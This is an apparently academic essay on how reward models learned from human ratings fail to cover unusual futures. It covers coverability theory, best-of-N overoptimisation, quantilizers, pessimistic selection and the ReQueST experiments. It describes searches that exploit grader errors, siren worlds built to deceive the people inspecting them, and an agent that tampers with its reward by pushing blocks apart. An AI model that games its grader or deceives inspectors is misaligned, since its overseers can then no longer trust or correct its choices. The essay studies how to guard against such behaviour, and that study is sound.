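People who rate ordinary futures will give higher marks to those in which nobody is in pain, lonely or unjustly imprisoned. A world of unconscious machines meets all three conditions. A value model that learned these conditions from ordinary cases might therefore give that world an excellent score, and a search for high-scoring futures would then be likely to select it.

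Ordinary futures are a poor sample because they all contain conscious beings, and collecting more ratings of them wouldn't fix this. If people instead rated lists drawn at random from all 2³⁰⁰, about half the lists would lack conscious beings, and ten ratings would have only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including none of those lists.

One well-chosen query provides far more evidence about a veto than a million ordinary ones. The system could take a future that people rated at 90, change only this feature, and ask them to rate it again. Suppose that, if there were no veto, people would mistakenly rate the changed future near zero one time in 1,000. A rating near zero would then raise the probability of a veto from 1 per cent to about 91 per cent. A second, independent rating near zero, after the same change to a different future, would raise it to 99.99 per cent. This assumes that the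 feature either vetoes every future or has no effect. A system that also considered partial effects would need to ask about a few more futures.

Designers with the list of 300 features could test each one this way with 300 queries, even if they didn't know which were vetoes. ReQueST might find the veto without a list, because it favours questions on which its networks' predictions differ. But if all the networks had learned to ignore consciousness, their predictions would not differ over it, so ReQueST would not favour questions about it.

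Prior knowledge could make even the single query unnecessary. Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about why consciousness matters, so a model asked whether a world without it would be good might well say no. A reward model built on top of that language model might still give a different answer. The language model's internal numbers may represent consciousness clearly, but the weights that turn them into a score are learned from ratings in which consciousness never varied. To use this knowledge, designers have to build the score from the language model's own judgements or include rated cases in which consciousness varies.

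Millidge suggests another safeguard, which is to treat a reward as bad whenever the system is uncertain about it. A simple version would reject any future with a feature setting that appears in no judged future. If 100 of the 300 features never varied in the ratings, the system would keep those 100 as they were and choose among the 2²⁰⁰ (about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰) futures that differ only in the other 200. This blocks every veto among the 100 fixed features without extra queries. It also rules out any improvement that depends on changing them, and it doesn't prevent disasters caused by new combinations of familiar settings.

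Philosophers have long discussed the veto in this example, so a designer would probably think to ask about it. But Moorhouse and MacAskill expect their list of possible moral catastrophes to be far from complete, and some features that matter may not appear in anyone's description of the future. A rule that rejects unfamiliar settings can't detect a change in a feature that the description leaves out. If there were five such vetoes, and a search had an independent 50% chance of avoiding each one, it would avoid all five only once in 32 attempts on average.

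## Whether only reachable futures need to be covered

If people's values don't extend reliably to new kinds of future, designers could try to cover fewer futures instead. Let R be the set of *reachable futures*, meaning those the system could bring about from the present state. The argument is that the query budget has to cover only R, not the whole space X, because a wrong score for a future the system can't bring about does no harm.

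Only reachable futures need to be covered, provided the system knows what its actions will do. If it expects a plan to lead to a future that people rated at 95, but the plan leads to a different one, nobody has judged the future that results. Some unreachable futures are still worth asking about. Few people will ever control a runaway train, but people's answers about one can reveal values that matter in other cases.

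The reply helps only if R is much smaller than X, and that depends on which actions count as available.

### Three versions of reachability

The widest version of R contains every future that is physically possible from the present state. This version excludes very little, since billions of galaxies are physically reachable.

A narrower version includes only the futures that a given system could bring about with its own actions. Even a very limited system may have many options. A program that can only send one 100-character message, using an alphabet of 30 symbols, can choose from about 5 × 10¹⁴⁷ messages. Nearly all of them are gibberish and lead to much the same future, in which somebody deletes the message. But a few might contain a very persuasive argument or the design of a new machine, and these could lead to widely different futures. There may therefore be far fewer reachable futures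 than messages, but nobody knows how many.

The narrowest version of R contains the futures that people can bring about through a restricted set of decisions. If they choose from a fixed number of plans, and each plan has a definite outcome, R can't contain more futures than there are plans.

The message example shows that counting actions can greatly overstate the variety of their results. Learning theorists have a measure that allows for this.

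### Coverability and cumulative reachability

In *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022) consider a system that acts over H steps. At each step it is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to another state, which may depend on chance. Let d(x, a) be the probability that the system, when following a particular policy, is in state x and takes action a at a particular step.

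Now imagine a set of data about that step, in which the pair (x, a) makes up a share μ(x, a). The ratio d(x, a) / μ(x, a) says how much more often the policy produces the pair than the data contain it. If a policy produces a pair half the time and the pair makes up 1 per cent of the data, the ratio is 50. The largest ratio for any policy, step and pair is the data's *coverage coefficient*. *Coverability* is the lowest coefficient that any choice of data could achieve:

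C = min over μ of [ max over policies, steps and pairs of d(x, a) / μ(x, a) ].

*Cumulative reachability* looks like a different quantity. Let m(x, a) be the highest probability with which any policy produces the pair (x, a) at a given step. Cumulative reachability is the sum of m(x, a) over all pairs, taken at the step where that sum is largest.

Xie and colleagues prove that the two quantities are equal. For a single step, let S be the sum of m over all pairs. If the data contain each pair in proportion to m, then μ = m / S, and no ratio exceeds S. No other data can give a smaller bound. If every ratio is at most C, then m is at most C × μ for each pair. The shares μ add up to 1, so S is at most C.

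For example, suppose one policy leads to situation 1 with probability 0.9 and to situation 2 with probability 0.1. Another leads to situation 1 with probability 0.8 and to situation 3 with probability 0.2. The highest probabilities for the three situations are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, which add up to 1.2. If the two policies never led to the same situation, the total would be 2. Coverability therefore measures how widely the policies spread across different situations, counting any overlap only once.

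The main theorem says that low coverability makes learning by trial and error efficient. The system repeats its task T times from the same starting state, with a total reward between 0 and 1 each time. It begins with a finite set F of candidate functions for predicting future reward. After each run it discards the candidates that fit the data badly, and then it follows whichever remaining candidate promises the most. If the promise is true, the system does well, and if it is false, the system learns something. Ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors, its average regret falls below ε after about

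H² × C × log|F| / ε²

runs. With 10 steps, a coverability of 100, a million candidates and a tolerance of 0.1, this is about 14 million runs. That is a lot, but the formula doesn't contain the number of states, and the system doesn't need to know which data would have given the best coverage.

Xie and colleagues also prove that coverability doesn't increase when the environment gains features that the system's actions can't affect. The position of a speck of dust, for example, can make two futures physically distinct. If the system can't affect the dust, the dust's position multiplies the number of states without making them harder to cover.

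However, the theorem is a limited reply to the argument. The candidates in F must include the true function, and working one step backwards from any candidate must give another candidate, which is a stronger condition. Xie and colleagues don't know whether the first condition alone would be enough. The formula also contains log|F|, so the designer still needs a manageable hypothesis class, and reachability can't replace prior knowledge about values. The system also learns by visiting states and returning to the start, which is possible in a game or a simulation but not with the future of the world.

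Coverage has to include the bad policies that the system might try, as well as the best policy. Covering the best policy alone is not enough. Every environment allows it, because the data could come from that policy, but some environments are still very hard to learn.

### Paths that branch and paths that rejoin

Considering only reachable futures reduces the problem less when different plans lead to different situations. In a branching tree where the system has A actions at each step and no two paths rejoin, each sequence of H actions ends in a different situation. For each of these situations, some policy reaches it with certainty, so cumulative reachability is Aᴴ. With ten actions and 90 steps, this is 10⁹⁰, roughly the number of futures in the running example, and all of them are reachable.

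If all the paths instead pass through the same k states at each step, there are only k × A pairs of states and actions. Each pair's probability is at most 1, so cumulative reachability is at most k × A, however many steps there are. Suppose a system makes one of ten choices each year for 50 years, and the world is always in one of 1,000 situations. There are 10⁵⁰ sequences of choices, but cumulative reachability is at most 10,000. If the value of a future is the sum of the values of its years, and the system knows how its choices affect the next situation, then 500,000 exact ratings (10,000 for each year) are enough to calculate the value of every sequence.

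The description of each of the 1,000 situations must include everything about the past that still matters. To detect the endless repetition in Yudkowsky's example of a mind without boredom, it would have to include which experiences had already happened. Two paths that led to the same kind of day would then count as different situations if their earlier experiences differed, and the futures would again form a branching tree. Bottlenecks therefore help most if the value of a future depends little on how it came about. There are fewer bottlenecks for someone who cares about kept promises, just deserts or variety, because these depend on what happened earlier.

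Designers may not know in advance whether the environment has bottlenecks. *Spanning capacity* allows for this by counting the states and actions that a class of policies can reach in the worst deterministic environment. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it and makes the same point as the reply, that a learner restricted to certain policies need only worry about the states they reach, even if other states have larger rewards. Small classes of policies always have a limited spanning capacity. But a low spanning capacity doesn't guarantee easy learning. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (2023) constructs a class of policies that is hard to explore even though its spanning capacity grows only as a power of the number of steps.

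### When people compare whole futures

In the theorem on coverability, the system receives a reward at every step, but a person who compares two futures says only which one is better overall. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) prove in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* that these overall comparisons can be nearly as good as step-by-step rewards, if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula and a future's value is the sum of the rewards at each step. Their bound on the number of comparisons still grows in proportion to the coverability of states and actions, with only about H times as many runs as before. In the 50-year example, people wouldn't have to say which year made one future better than the other.

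The method has to learn rewards and plans together. Chen and colleagues show that a system that first fits a reward model and then uses it to decide what to explore can get stuck gathering no useful information, and in the worst case never learns. They also describe a family of two-step problems with d unknown weights that are easy to learn with feedback on each step, but require a number of runs exponential in d when feedback covers only the overall outcome. Coverability is presumably very high in these problems, so the positive result would be of little use for them.

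Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove a result for language models that uses the coverability of whole sequences. For text, this is the same as the coverability of states, because the state is everything written so far and two different texts never lead to the same state. Coverability can be as high as Aᴴ, but it can be much lower if the designers restrict the policies. A system with only N policies has a coverability of at most N, since the data could come equally from each of them.

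The same paper shows that a small set of options doesn't help if the system rarely asks about some of them. In one example there are only two possible replies, so coverability is at most 2, but the original language model almost never gives the better one. A standard method that collects comparisons of the model's own replies may therefore never include it. If the penalty for departing from the original model has a weight of 0.01, the method has a substantial chance of still being well short of the best result after 134,000 comparisons. The paper proposes a bonus that makes the model try replies it would otherwise neglect. Covering reachable futures with a limited number of human judgements would need something similar, because otherwise the judgements could all be used on futures the system already tends to produce.

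### Armstrong's 25 decisions

Armstrong proposed a way to keep the reachable set small. People would identify 25 yes/no decisions that could affect the future of humanity, and consider only the futures that result from different combinations of answers. The decisions might be whether to switch on each of 25 very different AI systems, or something more mundane, such as which shares to buy or which charities to support. There are 2²⁵ combinations, or about 33.5 million.

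This number is small enough that people could conceivably judge every future. If 1,000 people each judged one future a minute for eight hours a day, they would finish in about 70 days, although a minute is too short to judge a future of humanity well.

Armstrong's main concern was siren worlds and other futures that win approval by manipulating the people who inspect them. He expects these to be rare because they have to meet very specific conditions. If one future in a billion were of this kind, there would be about a 3 per cent chance that 33.5 million random futures included one. He also expects the 25 decisions to give better results than 33.5 million random futures would, because people would choose decisions they believed were important. The restriction means giving up most of the best futures, as does choosing from a list of judged futures.

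He adds the crucial proviso that none of the AI systems may optimise for the inspectors' approval. Suppose one of the 25 did, and that it took control whenever people switched it on. People switch it on in half of the combinations, so it would have designed about 16.8 million of the futures to impress the inspectors. A search for the most impressive future would almost certainly select one of these. The estimate of one in a billion applies to futures that nobody has optimised, so it would no longer apply after the single decision to switch this system on.

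The proviso is harder to satisfy than it may seem. RLHF trains systems to produce whatever people rate highly, so designers would have reason to doubt any candidate they had trained this way. The 25 decisions also limit only what people choose. A superintelligence they switch on will make its own decisions, and the inspectors can't know what the 33.5 million futures contain unless they can predict those decisions. The proposal therefore works better for shares and charities than for choosing which superintelligence to build.

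### When new capabilities enlarge the reachable set

The reachable set can also grow after people have finished judging it, leaving their coverage incomplete. A tree with ten actions at each of six steps has a million possible outcomes. If people have judged them all and the system then gains one more action at each step, the number of outcomes rises to about 1.77 million, of which people have judged only 56 per cent. If the system instead learns to plan 12 steps ahead, there are 10¹² outcomes, and people have judged one in a million.

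Yudkowsky calls this the *context change problem*. A system that has learned to value smiles might at first be able to produce them only by making people happy. Its designers would see it behaving well and conclude that it had learned the right thing. It would start making microscopic smiley faces only once it could. The early evidence would be accurate but would cover only the options the system had at the time.

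New capabilities also weaken the result about irrelevant features, which applies only to features that the system can't influence. If a system can influence 50 of the 300 features, those 50 have about 10¹⁵ possible settings. If it gains influence over another 20, the number of settings grows a millionfold.

One could object that greater intelligence doesn't enlarge the reachable set. The program that sends 100 characters could always have sent the design for a new machine, and becoming cleverer only helps it find the right characters. But on this definition the reachable set is enormous from the start. If R includes only the futures that the system can find, it may start small, but it grows as the system improves. The reply works only if the set is small and stays small, and it's not obvious that any definition provides such a set for a superintelligence.

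Yudkowsky also doubts that people could list the reachable futures in advance, because an advanced system searches a larger space of solutions than they do. Learning theory provides a partial answer. The algorithm that Xie and colleagues analyse never needs such a list because it finds out what is reachable by going there, but designers would want to avoid going to a dangerous future. A system could instead predict where its plans lead and show people the results, although they would then depend on its predictions being accurate and its descriptions honest.

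Designers could limit the actions available to the system. In the running example, a system that can change at most two features of the present world can reach only 45,151 futures. A million ratings would cover them all, without any assumptions about smoothness or how the features interact. If the system can change up to three features, a million ratings are too few.

Such a limit has to apply to the results of the system's actions as well as the actions themselves, and the 50-kilogram limit failed because it did not. A system restricted to a few actions could use one of them to create an unrestricted successor, which would bring back every future the successor could reach. Designers could instead make the system prefer plans with a low impact on the world, but Yudkowsky wrote in 2016 that nobody knew a formula that plausibly captured the right notion of impact. He also pointed out that some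 undesirable extreme solutions might not have a large impact.

Limits on results would presumably be easier to enforce on a system that maintains software than on one meant to cure diseases or govern a country, because useful work in medicine or government changes many things at once. The more a superintelligence can do that people couldn't do without it, the larger its set of reachable futures is likely to be.

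The other response is to ask people for new judgements at each stage, before the system uses its new options. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, show for a simple class of language models that collecting new comparisons in each round can reduce the number needed to reach an error of ε from the order of 1/ε² to the order of log(1/ε). Their result assumes that the options stay the same while the model learns, but a system gaining capabilities keeps acquiring new ones.

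## Whether coverage can be relative to a particular search

A system that can reach a vast number of futures may consider only a few of them before it acts. A wrong score for a future does no harm if the search almost never selects that future. On this view, the value model has to be right only about the options a given search is likely to select. How much this helps depends on how far the search moves from the options people have judged.

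### The coverage coefficient

Suppose the options people judge and the candidates the search considers are drawn from the same *base distribution*. For a chatbot, this could be the distribution of the language model's usual replies to a request. Let B(y) be the probability of option y under the base distribution, and P(y) the probability that the search selects it. The ratio P(y) / B(y) is how many times as likely y is under the search as under the base distribution.

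The largest of these ratios, K, is the coverage coefficient defined earlier. If the value model has an average error of ε under the base distribution, its average error about the selected option is at most K × ε. This is because each option contributes its probability times its error to the average, and the search multiplies each probability by at most K. Similarly, if a set of bad options makes up a millionth of the base distribution, the search selects one of them with a probability of at most K millionths.

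Huang and colleagues mainly use an average ratio instead:

C = Σ P(y)² / B(y).

If ε is now the root-mean-square error under the base distribution, the average error about the selected option is at most √C × ε. This average is the sum of P × error, and each term equals (P / √B) × (√B × error). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum is at most √(Σ P² / B) × √(Σ B × error²), which is √C × ε.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 equally likely options and the search picks at random from the ten with the highest scores. This raises the probability of each of the ten from 0.1 per cent to 10 per cent, so K and C are both 100. If the root-mean-square error is 0.01, the average error about the selected option is at most 0.1.

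C can also be much smaller than K. If a search behaves like the base distribution except that it selects one option one time in a million instead of one time in a billion, K is 1,000 but C is only about 1.001. A rare departure barely changes the average ratio. That makes C a reasonable measure if the aim is good average performance, but less reasonable if that option is a catastrophe.

### How many candidates to draw

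Best-of-N selection, which returns the highest-scoring of N candidates, can't return an option it hasn't drawn, so K is at most N.

In the earlier example with a billion options, the best of 1,000 candidates had about a one-in-a-million chance of being the one worthless option that got the highest score. With the same value model, the best of 10⁹ candidates is that option about 63 per cent of the time. A system that makes a million choices, each from 1,000 new candidates, also has about a 63 per cent chance of selecting the worthless option at least once. One bad reply in a million would be an excellent record for a chatbot, but the same rate may be too high for a system that chooses between futures, because people might not survive a bad one.

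Armstrong used much smaller probabilities to make a similar point about siren worlds. Suppose that one random world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and one in 10¹²⁰ is deceptive. Deceptive worlds score highest, followed by acceptable ones, and the search returns the world with the highest score. A search through 10¹⁰¹ worlds has a 99.995 per cent chance of including an acceptable world and about a 10⁻¹⁹ chance of including a deceptive one. A search through 10⁹⁰ worlds would almost certainly find neither kind, and a search through 10¹²¹ would almost certainly return a deceptive world. Searching any number of worlds from 10¹⁰¹ to 10¹¹⁸ keeps the chance of failure to about 1 per cent or less.

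This window is wide because acceptable worlds are 10²⁰ times more common than deceptive ones. If deceptive worlds were that much more common instead, there would be no window. Designers would also need some idea of where the window is, unless they changed the rule so that the system inspected random worlds one at a time and accepted the first that passed. The chance that this world is deceptive would be about 10⁻²⁰, however long the search took. Armstrong agreed that this rule was better than what he had been thinking of.

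Nobody could run such a search. Lloyd's limit of 10¹²⁰ operations for the observable universe would allow only 10¹⁹ for each of 10¹⁰¹ worlds. A real system would have to generate promising worlds instead of random ones, which would change both probabilities. If developers had trained the generator to produce whatever impresses people, deceptive worlds might become more common than acceptable ones.

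### Why more candidates eventually hurt

Huang and colleagues work out how the regret of best-of-N selection depends on N. They compare it with a benchmark policy that gives good replies, and C now describes this benchmark. It is large if the language model rarely produces the good replies itself. If true values range from 0 to 1, the regret is at most about

C × log(1/ε) / N + √N × ε,

ignoring constants. The first term falls as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include a good reply. The second term rises, because a larger sample is also more likely to include a rare reply with a badly inflated score.

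With C = 16 and a root-mean-square error of 0.001, the formula gives these figures:

| Candidates | Regret from missing good replies | Regret from inflated scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| 3,700 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The best choice is about 3,700 candidates. By a million, the bound allows for the loss of everything.

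These are upper bounds, but the regret can actually grow in proportion to √N. Huang and colleagues add that developers may be unable to tell where performance will start to fall, especially since that point can differ between requests.

They also prove that no method given only the candidates' scores and their probabilities under the base distribution can guarantee a regret below a quarter of √C × ε, however much computation it uses. In the example this limit is 0.001. Best-of-N can't always get close to it, because in the worst cases its regret is of the order of ε^(2/3), whatever N is.

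Best-of-N does much better if the benchmark's largest ratio K is small as well as its average ratio. If K is also 16, about 110 candidates bring the bound down to around 0.01. Best-of-N does worse when the benchmark makes some replies far more likely than the language model does, because it then needs a sample so large that it also finds the errors.

### Limiting the ratio directly

The problem with best-of-N is that one number controls both how thoroughly the system looks for good options and how strongly it favours high scores. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed separating them with a *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer ranks the options in a base distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. The base distribution might weight actions by how likely a person is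 to take them.

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes no action more than 100 times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so its expected cost is at most 100 times that of acting on the base distribution. With q = 0.1, the limit is 10 times. These limits hold even if the costs are unknown, as long as they are never negative. If high-scoring bad actions have a total probability of 10⁻⁹ under the base distribution, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 selects one with a probability of at most 10⁻⁷, even if it first ranks a billion candidates.

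Taylor also proved that quantilization is optimal among methods that limit harm in this way. For example, best-of-100 selection has the same limit of 100 on the ratio, but if scores follow a bell curve, its choice is about 2.5 standard deviations above average, compared with about 2.7 for the quantilizer's.

Like the bound on average error, the guarantee depends on the base distribution. If a person's ordinary actions carry a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe, the quantilizer may carry a risk of one in 10,000. If the base distribution is uniform over all possible plans, most of those plans may already be useless or dangerous.

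According to MIRI, Taylor also showed that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A simple case suggests why. Suppose a disaster requires five particular actions in a row, and a person would take each with a probability of 1 per cent. The person would cause the disaster about once in 10¹⁰ attempts. If each of the five actions has the highest expected utility when its turn comes, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes all of them with certainty. Choosing the whole sequence at once would keep the risk at or below 10⁻⁸, but the quantilizer would then have to plan everything in advance.

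### Choosing by the lower end of the estimate

*Pessimism* means choosing by the lower end of an estimate instead of its middle. Suppose the value model puts one future at 95, give or take 40, and another at 80, give or take 5. A pessimistic system compares 55 with 75 and chooses the second future.

If no future is worth less than the lower end of its estimate, the chosen future is worth at least 75. The lower end of its estimate is at least as high as the lower end for the best future, so the regret can't exceed the gap between the best future's true value and the lower end of that future's estimate. A good estimate for one very good future is therefore enough to keep the regret low, however vague the estimates for bad futures are.

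The difficulty is making sure that no range has too high a lower end. A value model that has never rated a world without consciousness may give such a world a high score and a narrow range, and then choosing by the lower end wouldn't help.

Huang and colleagues avoid having to estimate a separate range for each option. They use the bound from earlier, which says that the average true value of what a search selects is at least its average score minus √C × ε, where C describes the search itself. This gives a lower end for the search as a whole. Their method, InferenceTimePessimism, therefore maximises the average score minus a penalty proportional to C. The solution is

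P(y) = B(y) × max(0, (score(y) − λ) / β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty and λ is chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that 90 per cent of the base distribution scores 0.5, nearly all the rest scores 0.9, and a one-in-a-billion option scores 1 but is worthless. If β is 0.01, λ is 0.8. The system never selects the options that score 0.5. Those that score 0.9 become ten times as likely as in the base distribution, and the worthless option becomes 20 times as likely, so the system selects it about twice in 100 million attempts. With the usual KL penalty at the same strength, an option's probability rises exponentially with its score, and the system selects the worthless option about once in 4,500 attempts. If the system instead drew a billion candidates and took the one with the highest score, it would select the worthless option 63 per cent of the time.

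In practice the algorithm draws a sample to estimate λ, then accepts each candidate with a probability proportional to P(y) / B(y). Drawing more candidates brings the result closer to the formula without strengthening the preference for high scores. If β is about ε / √C, where C again describes the benchmark, the regret is at most of the order of √C × ε, which matches the theoretical limit up to a constant factor. In the example with C = 16, this is about 0.004, compared with 0.09 for the best choice of N.

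Designers have to know ε and C to set β this way, but C depends on a benchmark policy that nobody has. In *Privacy Without Regret*, Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026) point out that a condition that depends on C can't be verified in practice. Their first method adds random noise to the scores before choosing the highest, which has the same effect as a KL penalty if there are enough candidates. They wanted to protect the privacy of the people whose answers trained the reward model, but the noise also limits over-optimisation. If the reward model's errors follow a bell curve, the right amount of noise brings the regret within a constant multiple of the theoretical limit. However, the number of candidates needed can be impractically large. With C = 16, an error of 0.001 and values between 0 and 1, their formula gives more than 10¹⁷⁰⁰. Jain and colleagues therefore propose a second method, which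 adds noise to InferenceTimePessimism instead.

### What happened in experiments

Huang and colleagues tested their method on school mathematics, harder competition mathematics, and multiple-choice questions in mathematics and chemistry. They had language models generate about 20,000 answers to each question. Four reward models, with 1.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, then chose among samples of these answers. Because the questions had known answers, they could measure true value directly.

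The results fitted the theory best with the smallest reward model. On school mathematics, best-of-N at first improved the accuracy of a small language model called Phi-3-Mini and then made it worse. With 8,192 candidates, accuracy was 5.6 per cent below its starting level. InferenceTimePessimism left it 0.9 per cent above, although this gain was within the margin of error.

Pessimism had less to correct when the reward model was better. With the largest reward model on the same questions, best-of-N improved accuracy by 13.1 per cent and pessimism by 12.4 per cent. Across the three sets of questions and four reward models, pessimism had the higher average in eight of the 12 comparisons, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The setup also gave pessimism an advantage, because Huang and colleagues chose the best β for it but fixed N at 8,192.

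They suspect that the differences were small because every answer was either right or wrong. The ideal policy picks at random among the right answers, so its largest ratio and its average ratio are the same, and best-of-N already does nearly as well as possible. They expect pessimism to help more where quality comes in degrees, as it does for whole proofs and presumably for futures, but they have not tested this.

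### Systems that don't search for high scores

All of these methods start with a search for high scores and try to limit the damage. The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that designers should avoid building such a search at all. If one part of a system grades plans and another is designed only to produce plans with high grades, the second part has an incentive to look for mistakes in the grading. Turner is about 95 per cent confident that nobody will train a grader that can withstand a planner of similar intelligence. The problem seems just as bad for simple goals, such as planting flowers, as for human values, so he concludes that it comes from the design and not from the complexity of what people want.

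To illustrate the alternative, he imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard. She could make him care about whether she would judge that he is working hard, or she could make him care about working hard. While the boy is young, the two motives produce much the same behaviour. If the son became superintelligent, the first motive would lead him to search for anything that made her judge him favourably, including a meaningless pattern of marks that confused her, while the second would give him no reason to look for one.

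Turner thinks that people mostly plan by considering a few options and improving the one that seems best, without searching for whatever plan would impress them most. A system that valued diamonds could do the same. It might start with a plan to do nothing, think of five changes, accept the first that seemed likely to produce more diamonds, and repeat this until it could find no improvement. It could also predict that looking for plans that fool its own judgement would not produce diamonds, and so avoid looking for them.

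If this is right, people's judgements don't have to hold up against a search for their weakest points. The system will still make mistakes, but it will come across them by accident.

Critics replied that a useful plan has to be unusually good, so something must have selected it strongly. Turner's outline shows how this can happen even when each step selects only weakly. Accepting one of five suggested changes makes any particular change at most five times as likely. After 13 rounds, a particular sequence of changes can be 5¹³ (about 1.2 billion) times as likely, which is enough to make a one-in-a-billion sequence likely. The plan may therefore have gone through as much selection as the best of a billion, even though the system never compares more than five changes at a time.

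Wanting to avoid mistakes may not help a system that learned the wrong value. If its trainers sometimes mistook pictures of diamonds for real ones and rewarded it for them, it might come to value the pictures too. It would then not regard a plan to fill the world with pictures as a mistake.

Turner answers that values don't have to be perfect. One student may care slightly more about grades and another slightly more about learning, but both will work hard at school. This is plausible for small differences in emphasis, but leaving a value out altogether can be much worse, as the example of pleasure and variety showed. Turner's proposal removes one reason for a system to seek out such gaps, but it doesn't ensure that the training data revealed them.

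Yudkowsky raised a more general difficulty in 2016. A system that only has to do well enough might build another system that maximises, because a maximiser would also do well enough. He thought it unclear how an instruction to limit effort could be made to apply to every part of a system and to everything it builds. He therefore regarded limited optimisation as an open problem, although he listed it among the few apparent alternatives to a value function that covers everything people care about.

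MIRI answers that a quantilizer will rarely hand its decisions to a maximiser if doing so is very unusual in the base distribution. It may be very unusual among most people's actions, but this is less clear for AI researchers, whom designers might want such a system to imitate.

### The price of staying close

The coverage coefficient, K, can be used to estimate how strong a search a given number of human judgements can support. Suppose people judge a million options drawn at random from the base distribution and find no bad ones with high scores. The designers can then be 95 per cent confident that such options make up at most about three in a million of that distribution. To keep the chance of selecting one below 1 per cent, the search must have a K of no more than about 3,300.

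For a single decision, this is disappointing. If values follow a bell curve and the scores are otherwise right, the best of 3,300 candidates is about 3.6 standard deviations above average, while the best of the million options people have already judged is about 4.9 above. If those options are still available, the system would do better to choose one of them.

A value model is more useful when each decision brings new options, as each new request to a chatbot does. But the risk then recurs with every decision. Keeping the total risk below 1 per cent over 1,000 decisions would require a K of about 3, which allows almost no search. Developers can use a larger K for chatbots because they can tolerate many bad replies.

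These limits apply to what the ratings can establish without further assumptions. Someone with good reason to think the value model will be right about unusual options can allow a stronger search, but they are then relying on a claim about how values generalise. A search-relative guarantee was supposed to make such a claim unnecessary.

Even a generous limit can leave a system far from the best options. Suppose again that each of the 300 features in the running example adds or subtracts one point. A quantilizer that picked from the top billionth of all random lists would average a little over 100 points out of a possible 300. To score much higher with the same limit, it would need a base distribution in which good lists were more common.

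People's own plans are probably a better base distribution than random ones, but the kind of plan that would justify building a superintelligence may still be extremely rare among them. If a plan has 50 steps, and a person would take each step one time in ten, the whole plan has a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. Many other plans might work equally well, so the system might not need a K anywhere near 10⁵⁰. But if all the successful plans together made up only 10⁻²⁰ of the base distribution, a search would need a K of at least 5 × 10¹⁹ for an even chance of finding one. To support such a search at a 1 per cent risk, people would have to judge more than 10²² options without finding a bad one.

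A system could stay close to what people do and still be very valuable. It could work thousands of times faster, never tire, and consistently produce work that a skilled person manages once in 1,000 attempts. A K of about 1,000 is enough for work of that quality, and a million ratings could support that K for a few decisions. Whether such a system would count as a superintelligence depends partly on the definition. But if people want a superintelligence because it could find a cure or a form of government they would never have thought of, its best plans will be among the options that their judgements cover least.

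## Asking more questions as the search proceeds, when some mistakes are irreversible

So far, people have answered every question before the search begins, but they could leave some for later. In *adaptive querying*, the system shows people the option it would choose, they judge it, and an algorithm updates the value model before the system acts. The search then runs again, and the cycle repeats until people approve a proposal.

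Asking people to judge the options a search selects directs questions to the errors that matter. In the earlier example, where one option in 100,000 is an exploit, a search through a million options almost always returns an exploit. If people judge each selected option before the system acts on it, they will reject about ten before reaching an ordinary option, worth about 3.4 on average. A thousand ratings of random options would have only about a 1 per cent chance of including an exploit.

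The number of rejections needed depends on how much the value model learns from each. In the running example, rejecting exploits one at a time would use up any finite number of questions, but a few rejections may be enough if the model learns something the exploits have in common. If the questions run out before a plan is approved, the system does nothing.

One correct judgement of the final proposal is therefore enough for the safety version of coverage to hold for the selected option, however wrong the value model is about other options. But people have to be able to recognise a bad proposal and to see every proposal that could do irreversible harm before the system acts on it. A system that acts thousands of times faster than people can't wait for approval of everything it does.

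### ReQueST with simulated and human users

Reddy and colleagues' ReQueST runs this cycle inside a learned simulation. Besides the queries described earlier, it composes behaviours with the lowest predicted reward, to collect examples of danger, and behaviours unlike any the user has labelled.

In the navigation task, the agent trains from one corner of a map and then has to start from the opposite corner, close to a trap. The comparison methods queried people only about places the agent reached during training, so they collected no judgements about the trap. They also wrongly extrapolated that continuing past the goal in the same direction was good. ReQueST could query people about any point on the map, including the trap.

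A setting in ReQueST controls how realistic the hypotheticals have to be. In the navigation task, ReQueST needed to generate positions that the agent would hardly ever have reached in training. In a car-racing game, it did best when every hypothetical was physically feasible. Reddy and colleagues note that users may find unrealistic cases hard to interpret and label. This could be a serious problem when people judge possible futures, because the futures that reveal most about a value model's errors may also be the hardest to understand.

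The users in these experiments were computer programs. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tested the method with people. The agent collects up to three apples in a 3D arena. In one version, it can fall off the edge. In another, the distance between two blocks determines its reward, so it can tamper with the reward by pushing them.

Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the simulator. Contractors spent only ten hours judging 700 short simulated clips, drawing a curve for each to show how good every moment was. The first 500 clips came from random actions. The other 200 came from a search for the highest and lowest rewards that the first reward model predicted.

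In the version with the edge, the ReQueST agent ate two apples on average. Training it involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, and all of them were mistakes that contractors made while exploring. The standard agent learned to eat all three apples, but fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge. In the version with the blocks, the standard agent pushed the blocks apart to keep its reward permanently high, and ReQueST was the only method that learned the task.

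Performance stopped improving after about 250 clips, which is encouraging for a finite query budget. But the search was weak because the planner compared only 128 random plans at a time. The researchers also added a hand-written bonus for eating apples, so the agent's goal didn't come entirely from human feedback.

Rahtz and colleagues point out that the method also relies on warning signs. People can give an agent a lower rating as it approaches an edge, but a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe almost instantly. The method also assumes that people can recognise danger, which may not hold if future systems tamper in ways people can't detect.

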